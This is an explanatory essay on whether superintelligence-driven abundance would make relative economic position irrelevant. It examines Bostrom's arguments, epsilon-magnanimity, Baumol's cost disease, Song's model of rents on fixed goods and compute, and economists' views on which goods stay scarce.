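# Would superintelligence make relative economic competition irrelevant through abundance?

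## What superintelligence, abundance and relative position mean

The argument from abundance is that AI far more capable than people could eventually make goods and services so plentiful that a small share of output would give everyone an excellent life. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, author of *Superintelligence* (2014), has set out this argument in several works. Some people go further and conclude that it would then no longer matter who has more than whom.

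The weak claim that poverty could end cheaply does not imply the strong claim that relative economic position would cease to matter. Relative position means how much income, wealth or access to AI someone has compared with others, and it could still matter a great deal in a world that had ended poverty with a small fraction of its output.

Suppose two people have incomes of 1 and 10, measured by what they can buy. A new technology raises those incomes to 100 and 10,000. Both people are far richer, but the ratio between their incomes has grown from 10 to 100. What, if anything, has the poorer person lost?

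In absolute terms, the poorer person has lost nothing and can buy a hundred times as much as before. Measures of relative position disagree about what has changed. The gap between the two incomes has grown from 9 to 9,900, and the poorer person's share of their joint income has fallen from about 9 percent (one part in 11) to about 1 percent (one part in 101), but their rank is the same. *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2020) uses "concentration" for income or influence becoming more unequal, and "permutation" for future wealth becoming less correlated with present wealth, so that people change places. The example is pure concentration, because inequality has grown and the two people have kept their places. The paper doesn't predict either change, but it says extreme versions of both are more likely in a transition to superintelligence than in ordinary times.

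Whether the poorer person should mind depends on what is for sale, what that person cares about, and what the richer person can do with 10,000. The argument's terms need defining first.

### The terms of the argument

*How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) defines a superintelligence as an intellect far better than the best human brains in nearly every field, including scientific creativity, wisdom and social skills. The definition leaves open what a superintelligence runs on and whether it is conscious. It excludes companies and the scientific community, which can do things that no single person can, because they are not intellects and do worse than one human brain in many fields. For example, nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community. Bostrom's 2014 book, quoted in AISafety.info's *What is "superintelligence"?*, similarly describes a mind that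 thinks far better than people do "in virtually all domains of interest". A chess program that no grandmaster can beat is not a superintelligence, because it only plays chess.

As of December 2026, superintelligence in this sense is still hypothetical, but the leading developers are trying to build it. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026), chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman treat superintelligence as still to come and call it imperative to keep building smarter AI. They also want limits on how far AI surpasses people. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports them saying they would "rather never build superintelligence" than surrender human control. By November 2025, Meta and Microsoft had set up teams to build superintelligence, according to Fortune (2025). In a post marking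 OpenAI's tenth anniversary, Altman wrote that the company was "almost certain" to build it within another ten years.

Bostrom and colleagues call a civilisation technologically mature when its capabilities bring economic productivity and control over nature close to the highest feasible level. Engineers today make a better solar panel every few years; at technological maturity, they would find no further improvement worth the effort. Superintelligence is a kind of mind that could bring a civilisation closer to this condition by doing science and engineering quickly. Its research could also bring closer such things as lives no longer cut short by ageing and spacecraft that build copies of themselves. Even at technological maturity, the land, matter and energy within reach would be vast but finite.

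Under full automation, machines can do all economically valuable work, so production no longer needs human labour. To supply a loaf of bread, for example, machines would grow the wheat, bake and deliver the loaf, repair one another and design the next oven. *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* describes a scenario slightly short of this, in which cheap machines replace almost all human labour, including scientific research, except where customers specifically want something a person made by hand. Full automation changes where incomes come from. *Superintelligence 17*, a reading-group guide to a chapter of Bostrom's 2014 book, summarises his expectation that, with little regulation and secure property rights, human wages would fall to about the price of the machine substitute and capital would earn all the income. The 100 and the 10,000 in the example would then be returns on what the two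 people own, or gifts and transfers, and neither person could close the gap by working harder.

A good is abundant when its supply meets all demand and uses only a very small share of resources, as with tap water in a rich, rainy city. A low price per unit is not enough, because people may want so much more of the good that supplying it still takes a substantial share of resources. A society is post-scarcity when most material wants cost almost nothing to meet. Its members would get food, clothing, medicine and travel as easily as a glass of water, but they could not all have a house overlooking the harbour.

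According to Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* of *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom says most earlier utopias kept scarcity and had a government distribute the scarce things fairly. Post-scarcity would instead remove most, but not all, of the need for a fair distributor. The Economist's *If AI advances mean machines can do the work*, also a response to *Deep Utopia*, warns that the label "post-scarcity" might mislead, because physical resources, above all land, would limit even an economic explosion. Settling space would add room, but only a finite amount.

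A contest is zero-sum when one party can gain only what others lose. An election for a single seat is zero-sum because each vote that goes to one candidate is a vote the others don't get. The change in incomes from 1 and 10 to 100 and 10,000 was not zero-sum, since both incomes rose. But the two people's shares of total income are zero-sum. Shares add up to one, so one person's share can rise only if the other's falls, however much total income grows. The same change can therefore look like a gain for everyone or a loss for someone, depending on whether one measures incomes or shares.

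AI developers already compete for relative position. Constantin reports that OpenAI said in a November statement that it had paused training and testing of its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost". A pause delays a laboratory's own work, which is an absolute loss. The competitive loss is relative, because it occurred only because rivals kept going, and no laboratory would have lost its place if all of them had paused for the same time.

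An access gap is a difference between people, firms or countries in the strength or amount of AI they can use. For example, one company might run the best available model on a thousand tasks at once while a competitor runs last year's model on ten. The effect on the party with less depends on what the AI is used for. A patient does not get sicker because someone with a different illness has a better AI doctor. But in a lawsuit, the side with the worse AI lawyer may lose a case it would have won on equal terms, even if that lawyer is superb by present standards.

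### Three senses of "irrelevant"

The claim that relative competition would become irrelevant combines at least three claims. We can separate them by asking what difference it would make if the poorer person's income stayed at 100 while the richer person's fell from 10,000 to 1,000. The ratio would return to 10, and only relative position would have changed.

Relative position is irrelevant to *welfare* if the poorer person lives exactly as well after the change as before it. It is irrelevant to *motivation* if neither person cares about the change or would give up any time or money to cause or prevent it. It is irrelevant to *power* if the richer person has no more control over the poorer one's life at 10,000 than at 1,000. These distinctions are similar to the ones Bostrom and colleagues draw when they observe that people have always struggled over "wealth, status, and power". As an example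 of the kind of conclusion their method could reach, they suggest that certain dimensions of economic inequality would probably become irrelevant and others more important than they are today.

The strong claim is true only if all three senses hold. Any one can hold while another fails, so each needs separate evidence.

Land shows how relative position can still affect welfare after people stop caring about it. Suppose the two people are the only bidders for 100 hectares and each spends the same fraction of their income on land. The land then divides in proportion to income. With incomes of 1 and 10, the poorer person gets about nine hectares. With incomes of 100 and 10,000, they get about one, despite being a hundred times richer. If the other income were 1,000 instead, they would get about nine again, so their holding depends entirely on the ratio of the two incomes. This is true even if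 the poorer person feels no envy and has no wish to compete. A commenter on *Superintelligence 17* suggested that someone who had been given the Earth would not worry much about failing to own the Moon, but the other bidder's income would still raise the price of land for such a person. The commenter added that whoever keeps multiplying, or owns a lot and spends little, will take more of the resources over time.

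Someone with a hundred times more of everything else may hardly miss the eight hectares, or may miss them badly if they need land for a home. The Economist takes this problem seriously for worlds that develop powerful new forms of intelligence but never settle space. People there might be fantastically wealthy, and could spend much of that wealth on housing, as people in rich countries do now.

People can also want to outdo others when doing so brings no power. In a society with equal and secure rights, the same AI for everybody, and no way to buy a vote, a judge or an appointment, wealth would give nobody power over anyone else. People may still desperately want to win the village flower show, or to own the original of a painting whose perfect copies hang in every house. Economists call such goods positional, because their value to the owner depends on others having less of them, and The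 Economist expects them to survive superintelligence.

Even complete automation might not end competition for relative position. In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom (2024) supposes that people develop superintelligence safely, govern it well, and then enter a condition of "post-instrumentality", in which nobody's efforts are needed for any practical purpose. Hammerton (2024), reviewing the book, distinguishes this from the post-work and post-scarcity societies of shallower utopias. Post-instrumentality goes much further than they do, but it removes the practical reason for effort, which people who compete in a flower show never had.

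In the remaining case, everyone lives well and one party holds all the power. Bostrom and colleagues describe two ways to ensure that modest wants are met from a small share of a very rich world's resources. Many actors with different values could each keep some influence over the future, or a single "extremely empowered actor" could happen to be generous. In their limiting case of concentration, one individual owns and controls everything. If that owner paid everyone else 100, and the owner's own income then fell by nine tenths while the payments continued, nobody's food, housing or medical care would change. Relative position is therefore irrelevant to the recipients' welfare, but it still matters for power, because they receive the 100 only as long as the owner chooses to pay it.

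One may object that depending on somebody else's goodwill is already a way of living badly, so the welfare sense fails here too. The objection has some force. Bostrom and his co-authors think that most people would much rather be certain of power over one life, their own, than take a 10 percent chance of power over ten lives and a 90 percent chance of none. If control over one's own affairs is part of a good life, the generous owner's dependants lack that part. The case works only if "welfare" covers goods, health and enjoyment but not control, and the word has that narrower meaning from here on. Otherwise, the question of who holds power could not be separated from the question of how comfortable people are.

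Some of the people building AI also distinguish access to it from control over it. Altman (2026) writes in *Our principles* that power in the future could be held by a handful of companies that use and control superintelligence, or widely by people. He adds that giving everyone access to AI is not enough, and that democratic processes must also settle the key decisions about it. A person might have free use of the best system in the world but no vote on what it will refuse to do or whether the free use continues next year.

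## Bostrom's argument from abundance, premise by premise

Bostrom's writings supply some of the premises for the strong claim, but he does not himself conclude that relative position would cease to matter. Anyone who wants that conclusion needs five premises:

1. Superintelligence makes most goods and services very cheap.
2. Those goods and services are what people mainly compete for.
3. People's wants for them run out.
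4. Everyone gets enough of them.
5. Having more gives nobody power over those who have less.

If all five premises hold, relative economic position matters little or not at all. Because of the word "mainly" in premise 2, the argument does not cover other contests, such as elections and flower shows. The weak claim needs fewer premises. Poverty *could* end cheaply if premise 1 is true, and it *would* end if premise 4 is also true.

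Big Think's *Philosopher Nick Bostrom’s predictions on life in an AI utopia* nearly draws the strong conclusion. The article presents *Deep Utopia* as a book about a future in which AI "eliminates most resource competition and human conflict", and supports this idea with a 1954 experiment by the psychologist Muzafer Sherif. Sherif put two groups of 11-year-old boys in separate camps in an Oklahoma park. Apart from a few insults and scowls, they lived in peace until he limited their resources and made them compete for food, which led to fighting. Sherif concluded that scarcity was one of the main causes of human conflict. Even if he was right, abundance would leave the other causes in place, and the boys were trading insults before he made food scarce.

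Bostrom wrote the three relevant works for different purposes, and none is a forecast that everyone will live well. *Superintelligence* (2014) is mostly about what could go wrong, and chapter 14 covers how far AI developers should collaborate. In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, he and his co-authors ask which political goals would deserve extra weight if superintelligence were on its way. They assume it will arrive this century and don't try to prove it. *Deep Utopia* (2024) starts by assuming that everything has gone well. In a podcast interview, Clearer Thinking's *The path to utopia* (2024), Bostrom said that the book does not argue for a thesis or try to sell utopia.

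### Cheap goods and the rivalries they leave

Bostrom asserts premise 1 more firmly than the others, provided that superintelligence arrives and does what its builders intend. He and his colleagues suggest that early superintelligences may quickly build better ones and speed up progress in medicine, energy and transport, and that the economy may grow several orders of magnitude faster than it does today. They cite an estimate by the economist Robin Hanson that cheap machines with only human-level intelligence could raise world output by several factors of ten within a few years. Much later, self-copying spacecraft could reach between 10¹⁸ and 10²⁰ stars, if no other civilisation is out there. Cheap production still depends partly on politics. In a passage of *Deep Utopia* quoted by Big Think, Bostrom writes that "the right economic policies" would bring about an age of abundance.

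The book sorts imagined societies by how many problems they have solved. Smith's Times of Israel blog post about it begins with a utopia of governance and culture, which could be feminist, Marxist or of some other kind. Next come post-scarcity and post-work utopias, and then the post-instrumental condition, which could be years or millennia away, according to The Independent. In a "plastic" utopia, people could also reshape their own bodies and minds. The scheme does not require people to be equal. A person with an income of 100 and another with 10,000 could both live in a post-scarcity or post-work utopia.

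Bostrom says something close to the opposite of premise 2. In the podcast he imagines two billionaires who both want the biggest yacht in the world. One has a 200-metre yacht, the other builds a 210-metre one, and the first then has to add 20 metres to get back in front. They could go on like this forever, and no amount of economic growth would satisfy both. He adds that a "solved world", his name for a world that has overcome its practical problems, would not fulfil everybody's preferences, and he thinks some people have unlimited appetites. *New Book Summary*, a newsletter's outline of *Deep Utopia*, likewise gives status as an example of something that would stay limited because of the nature of human values.

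Bostrom also thinks that rivalry absorbed much of past growth. Almost a century ago the economist John Maynard Keynes predicted that people would become four to eight times richer and would hardly need to work. Bostrom told Clearer Thinking that working time has fallen by only perhaps a quarter because "greed has triumphed over sloth". He said people took most of the gain as extra consumption, and spent a lot of that on clothes, cars and other luxuries to keep up with the neighbours or overtake them. He gave no figure for how much, so the remark is better evidence of his views than of how people spend. But those views are hard to reconcile with premise 2.

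Rivals could end some of these contests by agreement. If two billionaires each lengthen their yachts by 20 metres, they both spend money without changing their ranking. The Economist reports that Bostrom regards some competition as this kind of co-ordination failure, and that people who agreed to stop would have time for better things. But that gain would come from the agreement, which the billionaires could make today, rather than from abundance.

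Other contests are worth having for their own sake. Bostrom expects games to fill part of the time that work now takes, because players can choose a goal and rule out the easy ways of reaching it. A golfer, for example, could carry the ball to the hole but agrees to use a club. Astral Codex Ten objects that if people came to live in artificial bodies, the richest player would buy the best body and win. Players could write rules against that, but the review argues that even defining an unfair advantage would become hard. Wealth might then still decide who wins games, even if it no longer mattered elsewhere.

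Bostrom supposes that in a plastic utopia human nature would become "fully malleable". People could then take the more drastic step of removing their own wish to have the longest yacht. Arena Magazine argues that anyone who lived to see such a world would want to change. Anyone who kept the wish for the longest yacht would go on competing. If everyone removed it, relative position would no longer motivate people, though the cause would be the change in people rather than the supply of goods.

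Bostrom holds a limited version of premise 3. In the policy paper, he and his co-authors write that a small fraction of a vastly larger output could "nearly max out many values", namely those with diminishing returns to spending. They call these values resource-satiable. Feeding everyone well is a clear example, because people can eat only so much. The paper limits the claim to many values, not all, and to "reasonable expenditure brackets". *Superintelligence 28*, a reading-group guide to chapter 14 of the 2014 book, uses the same reasoning to offer hope that people may find it easier than expected to compromise over resources when more resources add little. It also records Bostrom's caveat that this may be less true in future if money can buy extra years of life.

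### What enough for everyone would cost

Premise 4 requires that the world be able to provide enough for everyone, and that whoever has the resources hand them over. Bostrom and colleagues illustrate the first part by imagining an economy so large that 5 percent of its output would pay every person $40,000 a year, plus futuristic health care and entertainment.

With a world population of 7.6 billion, the payments come to:

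$40,000 × 7.6 billion ≈ $304 trillion a year

For that to be 5 percent of world output, output must be:

$304 trillion ÷ 0.05 ≈ $6 quadrillion a year

A quadrillion is a thousand trillion. World output in 2017 was about $81 trillion at market exchange rates, or $128 trillion after adjusting for lower prices in poorer countries. The economy would therefore have to grow to roughly 50 to 75 times its 2017 size, which takes about six doublings. In 2017 the same payments would have cost more than twice the world's output even by the adjusted measure, so no redistribution could have funded them.

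How long six doublings would take depends heavily on AI. Over the past century, output per person doubled about every 35 years, and at that pace six doublings would take 210 years. Hanson has argued that once machines reach human-level intelligence by emulating human brains, the economy could double every year or even every month. Six doublings would then take six years or six months.

The authors argue that the case for a guaranteed income would be stronger in such a world than it is now. Today a guaranteed income would be far less generous, would take a larger percentage of output and might lead many people to stop working. The last objection would be much weaker if machines did the work. The authors also note that the ten richest Americans already give, on average, at about twice the 5 percent rate.

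The authors' calculation covers only the $40,000, so the health care and entertainment would have to cost next to nothing or come out of the other 95 percent. They also hold the number of recipients fixed. Later in the paper, they warn that digital minds, if societies grant them claims of their own, could multiply very quickly by copying. If the number of recipients grew twentyfold while output stayed the same, the $40,000 guarantee would use up everything. As one remedy, they suggest that anyone who creates a new mind should first set aside enough money to support it.

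With those conditions met, the example makes a good case for the weak claim but gives no support to the strong one. Output of $6 quadrillion is $800,000 per person, so the guarantee is a twentieth of the average. If the richest 1 percent received all the rest, each of them would get about $76 million a year, or 1,900 times as much as everyone else. Nobody would be poor, but the calculation gives no reason to think that such a gap is harmless.

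### Epsilon-magnanimity

The second part of premise 4, the handing over, needs very little generosity if output is large enough. Bostrom and colleagues use the term "epsilon-magnanimity" for generosity that is tiny as a share of resources but reliably present. In mathematics, epsilon usually stands for an arbitrarily small positive quantity.

Their example is a state so rich that 0.1 percent of its output could give everyone in the world an excellent life. Without that share, poverty would be widespread. If an excellent life costs $40,000 a year, as before, the state's output would have to be $304 quadrillion, fifty times the figure in the previous example. Giving 1 percent would provide each person with $400,000 a year, and giving 10 percent would provide $4 million.

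The step from 1 percent to 10 percent moves ninety times as much money as the step from zero to 0.1 percent, but it matters less. This is because the smaller step takes people from poverty to an excellent life, and people with $400,000 a year already have one. For a poor state, neither step matters much, since 0.1 percent of a small output would not relieve anyone's poverty.

The authors conclude that the most important thing in such a world is to minimise the chance that generosity is zero, even if this lowers the average amount given. Suppose one owner is certain to give 0.1 percent, while another will toss a coin and give either 10 percent or nothing. The second owner gives fifty times as much on average, but there is a one-in-two chance that everyone else ends up destitute. By the authors' standard, the first owner is much better.

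They apply the same reasoning to aims other than income. A social planner might care mostly about meat-eaters' preferences and only slightly about animals. In a poor society, the planner allows factory farming because it makes meat cheaper. As output grows, the cost of banning factory farming shrinks relative to everything else, and eventually even slight concern for animals is enough to justify a ban, though a planner with no such concern would never impose one.

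This works only for some aims. The authors have in mind aims that need only a little support to succeed, because nobody directly opposes them and they compete with other aims only for resources. The desire for relative position meets neither condition. My wish to be richer than my neighbour directly opposes my neighbour's wish to be richer than me, and giving us both more resources does not resolve the conflict. A generous owner can therefore give everyone a high income at trivial cost, but cannot give everyone a high rank, however much they spend.

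### Why the winners should share, and whether they would

Bostrom and colleagues give three grounds for preferring an epsilon-magnanimous future. Many people alive now would rank it higher because it would fulfil aims they cannot currently afford. Powerful people who are unsure which moral views are true could honour several of them with few resources. And most people want to be somewhat charitable, or at least, in the paper's words, "to not be a complete jerk". Bostrom and colleagues also make two separate arguments for sharing, both based on risk.

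One concerns people whom AI developers put in danger. The authors ask readers to imagine a little girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of artificial intelligence. If the transition to superintelligence could kill everyone, she shares the risk without having agreed to it, so fairness requires that she also get a commensurate share of the benefits if it goes well. Compensation usually comes after a harm, but nobody can compensate the dead, so developers have to compensate people for the risk itself, in the futures where the harm does not happen. The authors call this the Risk Compensation Principle. Because the girl's share depends on the danger she faced, a developer could pay it in full and still be a million times richer than she is.

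The other argument borrows the "veil of ignorance" from the philosopher John Rawls, who asked what rules people would choose if they did not know their own place in society. With superintelligence, some of the ignorance is real, because nobody knows for certain who will build it, or when or where. Suppose ten countries have equal chances of winning 1,000, and the nine losers get nothing. They could agree beforehand that the winner keeps 910 and gives 10 to each of the others. Each country would still get 100 on average, but none could end up with nothing. If the first 10 does a country more good than the last 90, all ten should accept the agreement.

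The agreement becomes less attractive to a country that expects to win. With a 90 percent chance of success, it can expect an average of 900 without the deal and 820 with it, so it might well refuse. According to *Superintelligence 28*, this is why Bostrom favoured early collaboration, although he saw that this is hard when few people recognise the project as important. As a first step he proposed the "common good principle", on which people should develop superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity and in the service of widely shared ethical ideals. He hoped that collaboration would also slow the race between developers, who may skimp on safety when the first to finish gains the most. A member of the reading group replied that everyone would support the principle beforehand, but that whoever gained the advantage would then be unlikely to share.

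These arguments are about what the winners should do, and Bostrom gives only a conditional answer on whether they would do it. In *Nick Bostrom Has a Plan for Humanity’s ‘Big Retirement’*, a WIRED interview from May 2026, the journalist Steven Levy pointed out that the United States is very rich and still denies services to the poor. Even if AI could provide abundance for everyone, he said, "we would not supply it to everyone". Bostrom answered, "You might be right", and said that everybody gets a share "if we do a reasonably good job on governance".

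Levy's objection is a good one, especially against epsilon-magnanimity. If voters refuse to help the poor because of the cost, growth will eventually make the cost trivial. Bostrom told Big Think that generosity generally becomes easier after a big windfall. But some voters may refuse because they think the recipients don't deserve help, and growth won't remove that objection.

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, also describes a world "if everything goes *right*" in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He acknowledges that AI companies can sound like propagandists when they talk about the benefits of AI. If a company leader goes further and promises everyone a high income, that promise concerns premise 4 and leaves open what people would compete for and how much power the company would have over them.

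### Power over people with less

Bostrom does not assert premise 5. In the part of the policy paper on "reshuffling", he and his colleagues describe four ways advanced AI could redistribute wealth and power, three of which would concentrate them in fewer hands.

Wages are more evenly distributed than income from capital, so inequality would probably grow if machines replaced workers and capital took a larger share of income. The first developer of superintelligence might also gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate the world. A government with automated security and surveillance might no longer need the support of its officials or its public. It could then keep more of the country's output for its own members and control citizens' behaviour in finer detail.

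The remaining mechanism is upheaval: fast, unpredictable change would ruin some firms, make some skills worthless, and make a few people who had placed lucky bets enormously rich. Diversifying would help only up to a point, because some new companies do not sell shares to outsiders, and much of the gain has gone by the time everyone can see which assets are rising. Even the richest, most careful investor could lose first place to someone who bet everything on one technology and won.

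Automated security threatens premise 4 as well as premise 5. A ruler who depends on soldiers, officials and taxpayers has a selfish reason to keep them fed and reasonably content. That reason disappears if machines replace them, and nobody could then make the ruler hand over even 0.1 percent of output.

Bostrom told Clearer Thinking that preventing war, oppression and other misuse of AI is part of the "governance problem". He expects solving it to take continuous effort by many people rather than one clever idea. He also said that the transition to advanced AI is perhaps the most likely way for the world to come under a single highest authority, if it ever does, either because one actor becomes strong enough to impose itself or because AI makes agreement easier. He believes existing AI could already analyse what everybody says and writes about the government. *Deep Utopia* "brackets" all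 these difficulties so that he can ask what would come after them.

The bracketing matters for anyone who cites the book in support of the strong claim. Bostrom begins by asking readers to suppose, among other things, good governance, which presumably keeps the rich from dominating everyone else. The book therefore assumes premise 5 rather than establishing it.

Other writers about automation focus on who controls it. Smith contrasts Aaron Bastani, who thinks we can have "fully automated luxury communism", with the political scientist Aaron Benanav, who expects elites to care more about escaping to Mars than about the "digital peasantry" they leave behind. Neither view suggests that ownership will stop mattering, since communism is a proposal about who should own things, and the elites Benanav describes can leave because they own the rockets.

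## When cheap production ends scarcity and when it moves it

Premise 1 is that superintelligence would make most goods and services very cheap. But abundance depends on the share of resources a good takes up, and that share may not fall with the price if people use much more of the good.

Suppose a household buys 100 units of a good each month at $1 a unit, and the price then falls to one cent. If the household now buys 1,000 units, it spends $10 instead of $100 and has $90 left for other things. If it buys 10,000 units, it spends $100, as before. If it buys 50,000 units, it spends $500, so the good takes up more of its budget than before the price fell.

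Economists call this growth in use "demand rebound," and they call it the Jevons paradox when it is strong enough to raise total spending. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel discussed the paradox in June 2026 with two economists, Alex Imas of Google DeepMind and Phil Trammell of the research group Epoch AI. Patel's example was coal in Britain about 200 years ago. He said the paradox requires highly elastic demand, so that a 1 percent fall in price raises the quantity sold by well over 1 percent. Imas gave insulin as a counterexample, and Patel added food, since people stop eating once they have had enough.

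Rebound does little to undermine the weak claim. A poor family that needs 100 units can buy them for $1 no matter how many its neighbours use, as long as one cent still covers the cost of making each unit. Rebound determines how much of the economy's resources are freed for other purposes, and therefore how hard people bid for things that machines cannot make more of.

### Baumol's cost disease

When some goods get cheaper to produce, the rest become more expensive by comparison. Suppose an hour's work yields either one loaf of bread or one haircut, so they cost the same. Machines then let a baker bake 100 loaves an hour, while a barber still gives one haircut. If bakers and barbers earn the same hourly wage, a haircut now costs as much as 100 loaves.

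A household that buys ten loaves and one haircut a month at first spends about 9 percent of the total on the haircut. After the change, the haircut would take 83 percent even if the household doubled its bread to 20 loaves. This is Baumol's cost disease, named after the economist William Baumol. Goods that resist automation take up a rising share of spending, even if nobody wants more of them.

Farming is the standard historical case. In his April 2026 essay *What will be scarce?*, the economist Imas notes that about 40 percent of American workers farmed in 1900 and fewer than 2 percent do now, although farms produce far more food. He warns that Baumol's mechanism is only part of the explanation, citing an estimate by Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri that changes in relative prices explain only about a quarter of such shifts between sectors. Rising incomes explain the rest, because people want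 different things as they get richer.

Premise 1 also cannot mean that all goods become cheaper relative to one another. Korinek (2024) makes this point in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, in response to the view, popular in Silicon Valley, that AI will make the prices of all goods fall dramatically. He argues that relative prices are what matter, and that they cannot all fall together. If the price of a robot measured in land halves, the price of land measured in robots doubles. One possibility he raises is that computers, robots and human labour become cheap relative to housing, energy and food.

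Full automation would change which goods are subject to cost disease. Haircuts became more expensive because only people could give them, and robot barbers would end that. In Korinek's account, land was the bottleneck before industrialisation and labour has been since. If machines can do all the work people do, the bottleneck moves again, to whatever machines cannot reproduce.

### Song's model of a fixed good

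How far scarcity moves depends on the rebound. Song (2026), in *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition*, works out the connection in an economy with three goods:

- The *automated good* could be clothing. Machines make *A* units of it from each unit of a basic resource, and competition keeps its price, *q*, equal to its cost, so *q* = 1/*A*. People buy a total quantity *X* and spend *qX* on it.
- The *fixed good* could be land. Its total quantity, *S*, never changes. It costs *p* per unit, so the total rent on it is *pS*.
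- The *basic resource* has a total quantity *M*. People can consume it directly or turn it into the automated good. Song measures all prices in units of this resource, so its own price is 1.

Each person's satisfaction is *v*(*x*) + *β* log *s* + *γ* log *z*, where *x*, *s* and *z* are the amounts that person has of the automated good, the fixed good and the basic resource. The function *v* gives the benefit from the automated good, and the weights *β* and *γ* measure how much people value the fixed good and consuming the resource directly.

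People who spend sensibly get the same extra benefit from the last unit of money they put into each good. For the fixed good, that benefit is *β*/(*ps*), and for the resource it is *γ*/*z*. Setting the two equal gives *ps* = (*β*/*γ*)*z*, so each person's spending on the fixed good is a constant multiple of their direct use of the resource. Everyone together uses *M* − *qX* directly, because the rest has gone into making the automated good. Adding up over all people gives Song's identity:

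*pS* = (*β*/*γ*)(*M* − *qX*)

If *M* = 100, *β* = *γ*, and people spend 60 on the automated good, clothing, then the rent on the fixed good, land, is 100 − 60 = 40. If machines improve and spending on clothing falls to 20, the rent doubles to 80, though the amount of land hasn't changed. But if people buy so much more of the cheaper clothing that their spending on it rises to 80, the rent falls to 20. The unit price of clothing fell in both cases, so we cannot tell from the price alone what happens to rent.

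Song calls the automated good abundant when *qX* approaches zero, which is close to the definition used here. At that point, rent on the other good reaches its maximum of (*β*/*γ*)*M*, or 100 in the example.

In the model, someone who owns no land can still rent as much of it after the rent doubles. Suppose the fixed good is 100 hectares of land, and this person has a tenth of the resource that remains after everyone has paid for the automated good. When the total rent is 40, a hectare costs 0.4. The person has 4 units of the resource left, spends half of them on land and gets five hectares. When the total rent is 80, a hectare costs 0.8, but the person has 8 units left, spends 4 on land and again gets five hectares. Better machines have given this person more clothing and more of the resource to consume directly, but no more land. The number of hectares a person gets depends only on their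 share of purchasing power and, if they own land, on their share of the land.

### Which way the rent goes

Whether people spend more or less on the automated good depends on how fast their desire for more of it weakens. Song measures this by the relative curvature of *v*:

*ρ* = −*x v*″(*x*)/*v*′(*x*)

Here *v*′(*x*) is the benefit of a little more of the good, and *v*″(*x*) is the rate at which that benefit changes as *x* grows. *ρ* is roughly the percentage by which the value of an extra unit falls when a person has 1 percent more. Doubling someone's clothing cuts the value of an extra garment to a quarter of what it was if *ρ* is constant at 2, but only to about 71 percent if *ρ* is constant at one half.

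In an economy of identical people, better machines raise the rent on the fixed good if *ρ* is above 1, leave it unchanged if *ρ* equals 1, and lower it if *ρ* is below 1. Song illustrates this with a simulation in which each person has 10 units of the resource and one unit of the fixed good, and machines become 100,000 times more productive. With *ρ* at 1.8, the price of the fixed good rises from about 2.8 to 9.9. With *ρ* at 0.6, it falls from about 3.8 to almost zero. Song chose these numbers to check the theorem, so they are not forecasts. But the theorem refutes the prediction that AI must drive up the price of land.

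### Compute with and without a rent

The supply of compute, the hardware that runs AI, is fixed only until someone builds more. Song shows that even a fixed stock does not guarantee its owners a lasting rent.

Suppose first that producers combine compute with the basic resource, and that customers want a fixed amount of output. As technology improves, the same chips need less and less of the resource to meet that demand. In the model, the owners of compute earn a constant multiple of what producers spend on the resource, so their income falls as that spending falls. In Song's simulation, the rent on compute falls from 64.28 to less than 0.000004. The number of chips hasn't fallen, but each does so much that an extra one would be worth almost nothing.

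Suppose instead that something caps total output, as a power line might cap a data centre's output. If customers want more than the cap allows, the price rises above the cost of production until they want only what is available. The difference between price and cost, called rent, goes to whoever owns the capacity. As production costs approach zero, almost the whole price becomes rent. In the simulation, where the economy has 1,000 units of the basic resource, this rent rises from 445.50 to 606.53. It lasts only while the cap limits output, so it would disappear if engineers raised the cap beyond what customers want.

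Computing has mostly looked like the case of the vanishing rent. Trammell told Patel that he likes a pessimistic version of Moore's law, in which the value of a computation halves every 18 months because people run out of uses for it so fast. Patel cited a finding by the economist Chad Jones that the share of the economy spent on computing has fallen, even though the number of transistors has grown perhaps a trillionfold. But computing capacity still seems to be scarce for now. Patel said that renting an H100, an Nvidia chip for AI, cost more in 2026 than three years earlier, despite better chips and far more compute in the world. His explanation is that smarter models make each hour on a chip worth more.

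### What the model leaves out

Song's identity relies on competition to keep the price of the automated good equal to its cost. A company with market power could charge $1 for something that costs one cent to make, and its customers would face a shortage that wasn't caused by a lack of resources. Korinek makes a similar point about patents, which can make life-saving treatments unaffordable for patients even when another dose costs almost nothing to produce.

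The model also includes ownership only as a source of income. Song acknowledges that, even when the rent is zero, an owner of compute may have control rights, such as the power to exclude users, see their data or influence politics. This matters for the strong claim because a fall in the rent on compute would not show that its owners had lost power over everyone else.

The model leaves out other factors that could change the size or direction of the effects. Builders put up taller buildings when rents are high, so housing supply is less rigid than land supply. People may need several scarce things together, such as a site and a grid connection. Some digital goods cost nothing to share with one more user, whereas each unit of Song's automated good serves only one person. Competition for status could also continue even after people had all the goods they could use.

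### What economists expect to stay scarce

Korinek distinguishes things that machines can reproduce from things they cannot. He calls a good scarce, as economists do, if its price is above zero, and he expects this kind of scarcity to last forever. The practical question is which goods will be scarce enough to take a large share of income.

Land is his clearest example of something that can't be reproduced, and he expects it to rise in value as the economy grows. He says high prices have always encouraged people to use land more sparingly, for example by building skyscrapers, and might eventually push machines to settle beyond Earth. Patel is less sure that ordinary homes would gain value, arguing that a house is valuable today mainly because it is near other people, which may matter much less when machines do the producing. Imas took this as a reason to doubt that a land tax could fund the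 income programmes they were discussing. The price of a suburban plot could therefore fall even if the supply of land stayed fixed, which weakens The Economist's suggestion that housing would absorb much of the new wealth.

Energy and raw materials are limited at any moment, but technology can expand the supply. Korinek expects people to get better at extracting both and at turning one into the other, for instance through nuclear fusion, until the only thing they cannot make more of is matter itself, or the equivalent energy. Energy and raw materials now account for a small share of spending. Trammell puts mining at 1.2 percent of American output in *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (Forethought, 2026).

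Trammell also gives a general reason to doubt that any single scarce input will come to dominate the economy. When something becomes expensive enough, people look for a substitute. They moved from animal power to coal, oil, gas and solar energy, and they learned to grow food on less land. Another of his examples is Coca-Cola Original, which had over half of American soda sales in 1940 and has under a fifth today. Its maker could restrict supply to keep the price up, but other firms kept inventing new drinks. The argument works less well for land as a whole, since even the best substitute for a farm takes up some land.

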